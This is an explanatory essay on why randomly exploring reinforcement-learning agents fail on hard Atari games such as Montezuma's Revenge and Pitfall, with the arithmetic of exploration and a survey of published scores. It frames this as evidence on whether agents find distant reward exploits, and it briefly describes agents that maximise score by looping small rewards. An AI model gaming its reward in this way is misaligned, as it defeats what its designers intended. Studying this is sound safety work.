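# Hard-exploration Atari games and what they show about the reach of undirected exploration

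## The games, the agents and the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Since 2013, researchers have tested agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, using the Arcade Learning Environment, software that turns changes in a game's score into rewards. Within a few years, agents reached human scores on a large share of these games. On a few others, the best known being Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, agents that explored only by random variation scored at or near zero. Researchers call these hard-exploration games because randomly varying the agent's current behaviour is not enough to find a high-scoring way to play.

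These failures bear on a wider worry about training agents on scores. A score is a stand-in for what its designer wants, and the behaviour that earns the highest score may be an extreme one that the designer would reject. Some AI safety writers call this edge instantiation. But training can reinforce only what the agent has tried, so an extreme behaviour that the agent never stumbles on becomes no more likely, however many points it would earn. If random exploration reliably misses high-reward behaviour far from what the agent already does, an agent that explores this way is unlikely to find a distant exploit. How reliably does random exploration miss such behaviour, and does the answer still hold for an agent that starts from a pretrained language model, whose first attempts are far from random?

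Atari games suit the first of these questions because players have mapped every room and treasure, so we know what the agents failed to find. The designers wanted players to reach those treasures, so the evidence applies to unwanted behaviour only if the difficulty of finding something depends on how far away it is and not on whether anybody wants it. That seems a fair assumption, since the agent receives a number in either case. It also implies that unwanted behaviour is easy to find when it is close by, as it can be. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the goal.

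### How an agent learns from a score

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, illustrate the exploration problem with a toy task called the "blind cliff walk", in which an agent has to cross a narrow path. At each position, one of its two actions moves it a step forward and the other sends it over the edge, so that it has to start again. The agent gets a reward only at the far end of the path.

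The agent's position is the *state*, the situation in which it must act. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the agent falls or reaches the far end. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. If the path takes five correct steps and an untrained agent chooses each one by coin toss, it will reach the far end in one episode out of 32 on average.

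What happens next depends on the training method. A *policy gradient* method makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out. On the cliff, the first success is much better than expected, so all five forward steps become more likely. Before that success, every episode gives zero reward, as expected, so the updates don't push the policy in any direction.

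A *value-based agent* learns to predict the future reward of each action and mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Its predictions estimate the action value, written

q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where R₁ is the reward that follows action a in state s, R₂ the reward after that, and E the average over what may happen if the agent then keeps to its policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, the first step along the cliff is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to an agent that never slips. An agent that has yet to see a reward has nothing to learn from except zeros, and its predictions give it no reason to prefer the path to the drop.

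DQN (Deep Q-Network), which researchers at DeepMind published in 2015, is the standard value-based agent. It uses a neural network to estimate action values from the screen. In an Atari game, the state is the condition of the whole console, but the agent sees only a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high. Its actions are up to 18 combinations of joystick and button. DQN and many later agents also "clip" the reward, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. Clipping lets the same settings work across games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude, but it has a drawback in Pitfall.

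### Undirected and directed exploration

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never learn about the others, so agents have to explore. There are two broad ways to do this.

*Undirected exploration* means trying new behaviour only through random variation in actions or parameters, regardless of what the agent has tried before. DQN agents usually explore with ε-greedy, picking a random action with some small probability ε and their preferred action otherwise. Policy gradient agents explore by sampling actions from the policy itself. Researchers sometimes call this step-by-step randomness "dithering" (e.g. Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*).

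*Directed exploration* uses a record or an estimate of what the agent has not yet seen. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) describes the classic version, in which the agent counts its visits to each state and receives a bonus for going where the count is low. On the cliff, a directed agent that had often stood at the third position and never at the fourth would have a reason to move to the fourth, while an undirected agent would still toss its coin. Sasikumar also notes that, until shortly before 2017, even very sophisticated agents relied on simple undirected exploration in large tasks. Counts are of little use when almost every screen is new to the agent.

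How much the choice matters depends on the behaviour's *distance*, which is how unlikely the agent's current policy is to produce that behaviour by chance in one episode. The coin-tossing agent has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching the far end of the cliff. Once training has raised the probability of each correct step to 0.9, the same agent gets across in 59 per cent of episodes, so the distance has shrunk even though the path is the same length. Distance therefore depends on both the behaviour and the policy, and every reward along the way can change it. If the third position also gave a point, the agent would learn to reach it first, and would then have only two coin tosses left to win.

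A *sparse reward* arrives only after a long and specific sequence of actions, with no helpful points in between. A *deceptive reward* is worse because it leads the learner away from the behaviour that earns the highest total. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must search a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few, so the reward is sparse. If the designer also penalises damage to the robot, which sounds sensible, the reward becomes deceptive too, because early exploration is far more likely to damage the robot than to find anybody. The robot may then learn to stay where it is.

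### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

Montezuma's Revenge came out in 1984. The player guides an explorer through an underground Aztec pyramid full of traps, and scores mainly by picking up keys and jewels and opening doors. Each level has 24 rooms in four rows of three, five, seven and nine. The player starts in the middle of the top row and completes the level by reaching the room at the left end of the bottom row, as shown on the map in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016).

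The first reward is a key in the first room, visible from the start. To get it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump from there to a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. None of these steps earns a reward by itself. A player who falls or touches the skull loses a life and restarts where they entered the room. After getting the key, the player has to go back and open one of two doors, which lead to more enemies and to laser gates that the player can pass only at the right moment.

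To finish level one, the player must work down through the pyramid, using keys to open its doors, and enter the last room, the treasure room. Gems worth 1,000 points each appear there, and after a short time the game moves the player to level two. Ecoffet and colleagues report that hundreds of precise actions separate one reward from the next. They treat finishing level three as solving the game, since every later level is nearly identical to level three. Play continues after that, and the score can keep rising as long as the player has lives left. Because points are so rare, researchers often also report the number of rooms an agent has visited, which Bellemare and colleagues consider a good measure of its ability.

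Pitfall, from 1982, has a larger map and fewer rewards. The player has twenty minutes to collect 32 treasures, worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each, from a loop of 255 jungle rooms. That is about one treasure for every eight rooms. Underground passages move the player three rooms at a time. The player loses a life to crocodiles, scorpions and tar pits, and loses points, sometimes only one, by falling down a hole or running into a rolling log.

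Those small losses make the reward deceptive as well as sparse. An agent that moves at random will lose points to many logs before it comes near a treasure, so the first thing it can learn is that moving loses points. Clipping makes this worse, because a log that takes away one point then counts as much as a diamond ring worth 5,000. When Ecoffet and colleagues trained agents on Pitfall, they found that clipping made learning nearly impossible, so they multiplied all rewards by 0.001 instead. Apart from its rewards, Pitfall is also hard because many of its situations look almost the same on screen but call for different actions, so an agent that sees only the current picture cannot always tell where it is.

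### How to read the scores

Published scores for these games are hard to compare unless one knows how the researchers ran the test.

Training is measured in two kinds of frames. The console draws 60 pictures a second, which Ecoffet and colleagues call game frames. Most agents choose an action only at every fourth game frame, called a training frame, and the emulator (the program that imitates the console) repeats that action in between. A full game of Pitfall lasts 72,000 game frames but gives the agent only 18,000 choices. A run of 200 million game frames, a common length in this literature, equals about 39 days of continuous play and gives the agent 50 million choices. Papers do not always make clear which kind of frame they count.

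Neither the original console nor the plain emulator has a source of randomness, so the same actions always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well by memorising one good sequence of button presses, without learning to respond to what it sees. Researchers commonly add randomness in one of two ways. *Random no-op starts* make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before play begins, which shifts the timing of the hazards. *Sticky actions*, which Machado and colleagues recommend, make the game repeat the agent's previous action with a fixed probability, usually 0.25, which adds randomness throughout the episode. Salimans and Chen used a recorded human game to train an agent that scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. Random no-op starts had little effect on its score, but under sticky actions its average fell to 10,000.

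The definition of an episode also affects scores. Some researchers end a training episode when the player loses a life, others only when the game is over. Bellemare and colleagues tested one of their agents both ways on Montezuma's Revenge, with sticky actions, and it averaged 143 points when episodes ended at a lost life and 1,127 when they ended at game over. Machado and colleagues advise using only the end of the game, partly because a signal for lost lives is game-specific information.

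Reported scores also depend on whether researchers use an average or a best run. Another agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained on Montezuma's Revenge averaged 3,439 points over five runs after 100 million frames, while one of those runs consistently reached 6,600. Later researchers have chosen differently among such results. For the 2016 work, Salimans and Chen list 6,600, and Ecoffet and colleagues list 3,705. An average is better evidence of how reliably a method finds something, but a best run shows that the method can find it at all, which may matter more when it finds an exploit.

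Human scores serve as the yardstick, and they vary even more. Ecoffet and colleagues give these figures, with the records as they stood in December 2018:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Human expert | 34,900 | 47,821 |
| World record | 1,219,200 | 114,000 |

An agent can beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge when the human record may still be more than 250 times its score, so "superhuman" means little unless the reader knows which human score is the baseline. In Pitfall, the record of 114,000 points is a perfect game. The treasures are worth 112,000 points in total, and the other 2,000 are presumably the points every player starts with.

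### Easy and hard exploration

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are the extreme cases in a larger group of hard-exploration games. In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore. They called a game easy if local exploration, such as ε-greedy, is enough to reach a high-scoring policy, and hard otherwise. The easy games include some in which ε-greedy agents find a "score exploit", a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated aim.

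Seven of the hard games have sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. The other ten have dense rewards: Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor and Zaxxon. A game with dense rewards can still be hard to explore. In Frostbite, for example, the player earns points for jumping between ice floes, and each jump also adds to an igloo on the shore. The player has to enter the finished igloo to reach the next level, but an agent can collect points on the ice for a long time without doing so, as Sasikumar explains.

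Researchers still test agents on games of this kind. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado evaluated a new agent on ten Atari games that require hard exploration or a long chain of decisions before the reward, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

The 2016 division is rough, as Bellemare and colleagues say, and needs some care as evidence. Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, is in the sparse group, yet in the same paper's results DQN learned to cross it while A3C, a policy gradient agent, scored zero. Whether random variation reaches a reward evidently depends on the agent as well as the game. The label is also somewhat circular. Bellemare and colleagues call a game hard because ε-greedy does badly on it, so the explanation for that poor performance has to come from the odds of reaching a reward by chance, not from the label.

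## Why random variation takes so long to reach distant rewards

An undirected agent reaches a distant reward only if its random actions happen to take it all the way there, and the probability of that falls very fast as the route gets longer. Training could raise this probability, but the agent needs rewards to learn from. Simple arithmetic explains both problems and shows which distant rewards random exploration can reach in a reasonable time.

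### What each method varies

ε-greedy varies single actions. Researchers usually start with ε at 1, so that every action is random, and lower it as the agent learns. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, trained standard DQN agents with an ε that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. Each random action is independent of the one before, so a particular sequence of k random actions has a probability of (ε/|A|)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of available actions. With ε at 0.1 and 18 actions, a particular sequence of three comes up once in about 5.8 million tries. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, point out that changing ε makes all sequences of that length more or less likely together, and cannot favour a useful one over a useless one. They also mapped where an ε-greedy agent goes on an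 open grid when its preferred policy is to walk straight down. With ε at 0.5 or below, it hardly ever left a narrow band around that line.

A policy gradient agent also varies single actions, but it has no separate setting for how often. Its network gives each action a number z, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(zₐ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

The agent draws its action from these probabilities, so how much it explores depends on what it has learned. If two actions are available and their numbers differ by 5, the agent has a 1 in 149 chance of picking the lower-numbered one. If they differ by 10, the chance is 1 in 22,000. An agent that becomes sure of its policy therefore almost stops exploring.

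The *entropy bonus* slows this down. Entropy measures how random the policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

A policy's entropy is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the A3C agent, adds this entropy, multiplied by a weight β that the researcher sets, to what the agent maximises. This is meant to keep the policy from settling too early on a poor routine. The bonus does not depend on where the agent is, so an equally random choice of action earns as much on the ten-millionth visit to the first room as in a room the agent has never entered.

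Choosing β is difficult. Salimans and Chen had to tune it carefully on Montezuma's Revenge, because an agent that acted too randomly made too many mistakes to reach the target score, while one that acted too predictably stopped learning. They found no settings that worked for Gravitar and Pitfall.

Parameter noise varies the whole policy at once. Plappert and colleagues add random numbers to the policy network's weights at the start of each episode and keep the altered network until the episode ends. The agent then responds the same way whenever it meets the same state, so it may walk steadily to the right where an ε-greedy agent would jitter on the spot. On a chain of positions with a reward of 0.001 at the near end and 1 at the far end, ε-greedy failed completely once the chain was moderately long, and parameter noise did much better. Plappert and colleagues acknowledge that this test favors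 their method somewhat, because always going right solves the chain. The method would be less suited to a task that needs a different action in each state. On 21 Atari games, parameter noise often beat ε-greedy, especially in games that reward consistency, such as Freeway, but it could not explore well enough for Montezuma's Revenge.

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, let training adjust the amount of noise on each weight. Their version of DQN draws new noise before every action, so it may take a different action in the same state a moment later.

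None of these methods uses a record of where the agent has been to choose what it tries next. DQN stores its recent experience (up to a million steps in the agents that Plappert and colleagues trained), but uses it only to improve its predictions. An agent that has run into the skull ten thousand times is therefore no more likely to try a new kind of jump on the next attempt, unless some reward has changed its policy.

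As long as the policy stays the same, attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. If each one succeeds with probability P, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − P)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nP) when P is small. About 37 per cent of agents will still have found nothing after 1/P attempts, and about 5 per cent after 3/P.

### How obstacles multiply

Salimans and Chen split the route to the first key of Montezuma's Revenge into five stages, one for each of the three ladders, one for the rope and one for the skull. The probability of reaching the key is the product of the probabilities of getting through each stage, so it is far smaller than any one of them. They report that an agent pressing buttons uniformly at random gets a reward about once in half a million steps.

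Suppose, for illustration, that an agent passes each obstacle with probability 1/14. It will then pass five in a row about once in 540,000 attempts, and ten in a row about once in 290 billion. The 1/14 is chosen to give a number of the same order as the one Salimans and Chen report. Real obstacles differ in difficulty, and each attempt takes many steps. But for any fixed probability, doubling the number of obstacles squares the number of attempts needed.

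Half a million steps is not long by the standards of this research. If the steps Salimans and Chen count are choices, an agent pressing random buttons would collect the first key about a hundred times in a common training run of 50 million choices, so undirected exploration can reach it. But an agent that made 50 million attempts at a reward behind ten such obstacles would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of succeeding even once.

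A single agent will almost certainly miss the reward, but across a thousand independent runs of the same size, the chance that at least one agent reaches it is about 16 per cent. Anyone who relies on random exploration not to find a behaviour has to count the attempts that all the agents will make.

The placement of rewards also matters a great deal. If the agent gets a reward after the fifth obstacle and learns to pass the first five every time, it then needs about another 540,000 attempts to pass the other five, for a total of about 1.1 million instead of 290 billion. The total is so much smaller because the attempts needed for each half are added instead of multiplied. The number of attempts therefore depends much more on the longest stretch without a reward than on the length of the whole route.

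Salimans and Chen measured this growth on the blind cliff walk. They varied the length of the path, N, and had the agent learn each position separately, so that learning at one position didn't help at another. They counted how many steps a standard policy gradient method needed to solve the task with 95 per cent probability, averaging over 20 random seeds. When every episode began at the normal start, the number of steps grew exponentially with N, as expected if an untrained agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the end even once.

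The backward algorithm starts episodes from states in a recorded success, first just before the end and then further back as the agent learns. The agent needs on the order of N steps to learn what to do at each of N positions, so the total number of steps grows only with N². For a path of 40 steps, 2ᴺ is about 1.1 trillion and N² is 1,600.

An agent does not need a demonstration to avoid the exponential cost. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, give a bound for R-MAX, a directed algorithm that seeks out actions it has not yet tried. In a task without randomness, with S states, A actions and episodes of T steps, it needs at most about S × A × T steps. On the 40-step cliff that comes to roughly 3,200, from the normal start. So the cliff is hard for agents that explore at random, but it isn't hard in itself.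 (R-MAX is little help in a full Atari game, where the number of states is enormous.)

### How a policy gradient treats rare successes

Waiting for the first success is only part of the cost. The agent must also learn from it, and a policy gradient learns slowly from things that seldom happen. The method changes the parameters of the policy in the direction

∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Aₜ ],

where J is the expected total reward, aₜ is the action the agent took in state sₜ, and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Aₜ is the *advantage*, which is how much better things turned out after that action than the agent expected. In practice, the agent estimates the average E from the episodes it has just played.

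Until the first reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient estimate. If the agent has an entropy bonus, that is the only term left, and it pushes the policy towards uniform randomness, which is roughly where an untrained agent started. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that an agent that has never seen a reward needs some drive that does not come from its data. Without one, it may need exponentially large amounts of data to learn even simple problems.

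Now suppose the agent does produce the better behaviour, but rarely. The simplest case is a single choice between two actions, where the first earns D points more than the second. The agent picks the first with probability p, using a softmax over two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Its expected reward is the second action's reward plus pD. The first action therefore has an advantage of D(1 − p), and the second has an advantage of −Dp.

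For a softmax policy, the gradient for each number is the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes a proof. If training follows this gradient, then

dz₁/dt = p · D(1 − p)

dz₂/dt = (1 − p) · (−Dp).

The gap between z₁ and z₂ widens at the difference of these rates, 2Dp(1 − p). A small change in the gap changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, because of the shape of the softmax. Multiplying the two gives

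dp/dt = 2D p²(1 − p)².

Here t is training time, measured as the number of updates times their size. While p is small, the last factor is close to 1, so p grows at a rate of about 2Dp². The rate depends on p squared because the agent rarely takes the action when p is small, and because the softmax then turns each increase in z₁ into only a small increase in p.

Solving the equation shows that an action starting at probability p takes about 1/(2Dp) units of time to reach one half. With D at 1, an action that starts at 1 in 100 takes 54 units, one that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about 5,000, and one that starts at 1 in a million takes about 500,000. A bigger reward shortens this time only in proportion, so a behaviour that is a hundred times rarer needs a lead a hundred times larger to take over in the same time. In the blind cliff walk, where the agent must make N correct choices in a row,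 the same calculation shows that growth is up to N times faster but still depends on the square of the probability.

A rare behaviour also has to compete with common ones. Suppose an agent produces one mildly good behaviour in a tenth of its episodes and a far better one in a millionth. The push on each is its probability times its advantage, so the better behaviour needs an advantage 100,000 times as large to get an equal push. Otherwise the agent settles into the mildly good one, which makes the better one rarer still. If the agent clips its rewards, a single huge reward cannot make up the difference.

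*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a stronger result for long chains. Its example has H + 2 states and four actions. If the agent takes the action leading towards the goal with a probability below 1/4 in every state, which is slightly worse than choosing at random, then on a long enough chain the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy falls short of the best one by about (H + 1)/8 in discounted reward. At H = 600, the shortfall is at least 75 and the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹, which is too small to represent in the 32-bit numbers commonly used to train neural networks. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that also use the curvature of the reward have the same problem.

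These are exact gradients, averaged over every possible episode. An agent that estimates the gradient from a sample of episodes will usually get exactly zero. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a gradient can be tiny because the policy is nearly optimal or because the agent hardly ever visits the states where it could do better. A score that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that no better-scoring behaviour, wanted or unwanted, exists.

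There are also proofs that softmax policy gradients eventually find the best policy. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues requires that episodes can begin in any state, so it does not cover Atari games, which always begin in the same place. Convergence can also be very slow. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks that take exponential time even with exact gradients and favourable starting conditions. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to the probability of the best action getting close to zero, as in the two-action example.

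### How penalties teach an agent to stand still

Pitfall's rewards are deceptive as well as sparse. Ecoffet and colleagues report that, as a result, agents learn to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

Suppose an agent running at random loses 100 points to logs and holes in a typical episode, and finds a treasure worth 4,000 points once in a thousand episodes. It then gains an average of 4 points per episode from treasure and loses 100 to hazards, whereas it would lose nothing by standing still. The actions that led to the logs get negative advantages, so a policy gradient makes them less likely. A value-based agent learns negative values for running and a value of zero for standing, so it mostly stands still. Both agents have learned correctly from the rewards they have seen.

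In this example, running breaks even only if the agent finds a treasure in one episode out of 40. With clipped rewards, the agent would have to find one treasure for every accident.

Training can also make the agent less likely to reach the treasure by chance. If the treasure is 20 correct moves away and training halves the probability of each move, the agent becomes about a million times less likely to reach it. More training of the same kind will not help, because the agent now produces even fewer of the episodes that could change its policy. An unintended exploit would be just as hard to find if the first steps towards it lost points. But a designer who adds penalties to prevent exploits may also keep the agent from doing anything useful, as with the rescue robot that stays where it is.

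### When random exploration is fast enough

In the worst case for random exploration, only one sequence of actions earns the reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan prove that an agent choosing among A actions at each of T steps may then have to try nearly all Aᵀ possible sequences. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, on some tasks, agents that make random changes to their current best policy also need exponentially many samples to find a good one. Yet agents that explore this way play many Atari games well, so most tasks must be easier than the worst case.

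Random variation reaches a distant reward sooner when many routes lead to it. On the blind cliff walk, one wrong action ends the episode, so only one sequence works. Suppose instead that a wrong action leaves the agent where it is. A coin-tossing agent that needs five forward steps and has 20 tosses will then get across in 99.4 per cent of episodes, because the five successes can come anywhere among the 20 tosses. If a wrong action moves the agent one step back, the crossing takes longer, but the time still grows only with the square of the path's length. The time grows exponentially because of mistakes that the agent cannot undo, which are common in Montezuma's Revenge.

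Random exploration can also go further if the agent repeats its actions. Dabney and colleagues changed ε-greedy so that the agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps. The probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n², so most repeats are short and a few are very long. On a grid with four directions, an agent that picks every step at random has about a 1 in a million chance of moving right for its next ten steps. With random repeats, a single draw has about a 1 in 63 chance of sending it right for at least ten steps. The agent covers ground much better this way, but its exploration is still undirected because it doesn't remember where it has been.

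Dabney and colleagues tested the method with R2D2, a successor to DQN, on 57 Atari games. It improved results on the hard-exploration games and worsened them little or not at all on the others. The agent's average shortfall against human players across all 57 games fell from 0.102 to 0.077 on the paper's scale.

Repeating an action helps when it does roughly the same thing everywhere. Dabney and colleagues expect repetition to do worse than ordinary ε-greedy on a grid full of mines or in a maze that turns every few steps. An agent that repeats actions may also waste thousands of steps running into a wall. The path to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge looks more like the maze, because the agent has to climb, jump and change direction at the right moments.

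The third reason has to do with how much an agent can learn from clumsy play. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan study a very simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At the first step of a task, GORP tries each action in turn, plays on at random until the end of the episode, and repeats this m times for each action. It then keeps the action with the best average score, moves on to the second step and does the same there. If looking at one action at a time is not enough, it can test every sequence of k actions instead. The *effective horizon* of a task is

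H = min over k of (k + log_A mₖ),

where mₖ is the number of repeats that GORP needs, at a given k, to find the best policy at least half the time. GORP then needs T²Aᴴ steps in total, so the cost is exponential in the effective horizon H and not in the full length T.

In a task of 50 steps with two actions at each, if only one complete sequence earns a reward, random play after a correct first action reaches the reward once in 2⁴⁹ episodes on average. GORP needs so many repeats to identify the better first action that the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If each correct action earns a point, a few episodes are enough to show which first action is better, and the effective horizon is close to 1.

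It remains close to 1 if the agent gets all its points together at the end. Random play still scores slightly higher after a correct action than after a wrong one, so the agent can learn the steps one at a time. A late reward is therefore not necessarily sparse. Learning depends on whether doing part of the behaviour earns part of the reward. This also applies to unintended exploits. An exploit that earns a little reward when done badly and more when done well is easy to learn, even if an untrained agent would almost never perform it perfectly.

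To find out how common such tasks are, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks from common benchmarks, 67 of them based on Atari games. They recorded every state of each task to calculate its properties exactly. In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent can play perfectly by always taking the action with the best average result when play is random afterwards. They also trained PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, on every task for five million steps. It found the best policy in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

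For the first 50 steps of Freeway, for example, with three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of training. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million steps. This is still pessimistic, since PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The tasks in BRIDGE are 10 to 200 steps long, partly because longer ones have too many states to list, while a full game of Pitfall allows 18,000 choices. The results therefore show that random exploration is often good enough over short stretches, but not that it can find a reward on the far side of the map.

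Randomness in the game does not seem to change this much. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added sticky actions to the BRIDGE tasks. In more than half of them, always choosing the action that would score best on average if all later actions were random still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible score. They also built SQIRL, an algorithm that explores purely at random and then trains a neural network on the results. SQIRL found the best policy in 85 per cent of the tasks where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the tasks where both failed. This suggests that all three algorithms depend on the same property of the task.

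Later work has tried to explain these results. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical account of why the effective horizon predicts success, and supports it with experiments on small tasks. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, in a class of tasks that includes mathematics problems for language models, the best action when all later actions are random is also the best action overall. In these tasks, each choice leads to a separate branch, and the only reward is for a correct answer at the end.

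That proof shows which action to choose once the agent knows the averages, but learning them may still take a very long time. In the 50-step task with a single rewarded sequence, for example, random play needs about 2⁴⁹ episodes to find any difference between the first two actions. The number of episodes needed depends on how often the starting policy succeeds, and that policy need not be uniformly random. In 82 of the BRIDGE tasks, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan also started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar tasks. When they recalculated the effective horizon with those policies in place of random play, it accurately predicted how much starting from them would change the training time.

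## How agents without novelty bonuses scored

If the arithmetic is right, an agent that explores at random should occasionally reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge and almost never reach a treasure in Pitfall. Researchers routinely test new Atari agents on both games, so this prediction can be checked against published scores. Most of these agents have no *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely or never seen.

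### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

DeepMind trained the original DQN for 200 million frames on each game, and it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in the 2015 results. The larger systems that followed included A3C (2016), which learns from several copies of the game at once, and Ape-X and IMPALA (both 2018), which spread the playing over many processors. Ape-X builds on DQN, and IMPALA uses policy gradients.

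In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues summarised the results of all four agents. None had scored more than 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about half the average human score, and none had finished the first level. On Pitfall, none had scored above zero. Some had trained for up to 22 billion frames, more than eleven years of continuous play.

A 110-fold increase in frames, from 200 million to 22 billion, seems to have done little to improve scores. That fits the earlier illustration, in which an agent passes each obstacle with probability 1/14 and 110 times as much play gets it past fewer than two more obstacles. The comparison is loose because the agents also differed in how they learned.

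The summary leaves out agents that learned from human demonstrations and agents whose test games had no randomness. These exclusions matter most for Pitfall. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives zero as the best earlier score on Pitfall with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, but notes that some algorithms have scored points without them. Sticky actions are the right condition for testing whether an agent has learned to play. Scores without them still matter to someone worried about exploits, because an agent that memorises one lucky sequence of button presses may still have found an exploit.

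### Finding a reward and learning from it

An agent can score zero because it never reached a reward, or because it reached one and failed to learn from it. Only the first is evidence about exploration. The second is much weaker reassurance that the agent will keep failing, since a better learning method could teach it to repeat those rare successes reliably.

DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge is puzzling. At the rate Salimans and Chen report, random play should reach the first key about 100 times in 200 million frames, or about 400 times if their steps are frames.

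DQN probably did train on the moments when it picked up a key. It stores its latest million *transitions*, each consisting of one action, the screens before and after it, and the reward. In DeepMind's 2015 settings, the agent trains on 32 randomly chosen transitions after every four actions. A transition therefore stays in memory for 250,000 updates, during which DQN draws 8 million samples, an average of eight per transition. The chance that a particular transition is never drawn is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000.

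If DQN collected a hundred keys in a full run, about 800 of its 400 million training samples would contain a reward, or about one every 15,600 updates.

The value of the key also spreads slowly. DQN trains each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state, so value moves back along the route one step at a time. It takes the next-state predictions from an older copy of its network, which it replaces every 10,000 updates, or 40,000 choices. A successful run stays in memory for about 25 replacements. If the network learned about every screen separately, the value of the key would spread back only about 25 choices in that time, which is less than two seconds of play and shorter than the route to the key. In practice, what the network learns about one screen also changes its predictions for similar screens, so value can spread further.

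Still, the most likely explanation is that DQN picked up far fewer than a hundred keys. The estimate of a hundred is for an agent that presses buttons at random throughout training, but DQN does so only at the start. Its ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps, in which even a fully random agent would collect only two keys on average. After that, DQN takes the action it estimates to be best more than nine times out of ten. Each of the other 17 actions comes up only a tenth as often as under random play, so a sequence of three such actions is a thousand times rarer.

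If the action DQN values most highly happens to be the right one, the agent takes it about 16 times as often as a random agent would. But before the first reward, nothing in training steers those values towards reaching the key, and the agent will mostly walk into a wall if that action has the highest value.

Reward clipping explains little of the low score, because it turns the 100 points for the key into 1, which is still the only positive reward the agent has seen. Discounting matters more. DQN's discount factor of 0.99 shrinks a reward 100 choices away to 0.37 of its size, so the first key should still affect what the agent learns. It shrinks a reward 500 choices away to less than 0.01 of its size, which makes the later parts of the game hard to learn even for an agent that reaches them.

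DQN's score of zero therefore seems to result mainly from a failure to find rewards, made worse by slow learning. A test score alone cannot confirm this, because it does not include the keys an agent picked up during training. Researchers who want to use test scores as evidence about exploration would also have to count those keys.

Planning algorithms isolate the search problem because they do not have to learn a policy. UCT, for example, tries many sequences of future actions in the emulator before each move, but it also scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the game having too many possible states for UCT to explore effectively.

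In Skiing, the player steers down a slope between gates, and the game penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run. Every run produces a score, so the agent does not have to search for one, but it has trouble working out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalty. Before 2021, the best algorithm scored −10,386 with sticky actions, compared with −4,336 for an average human.

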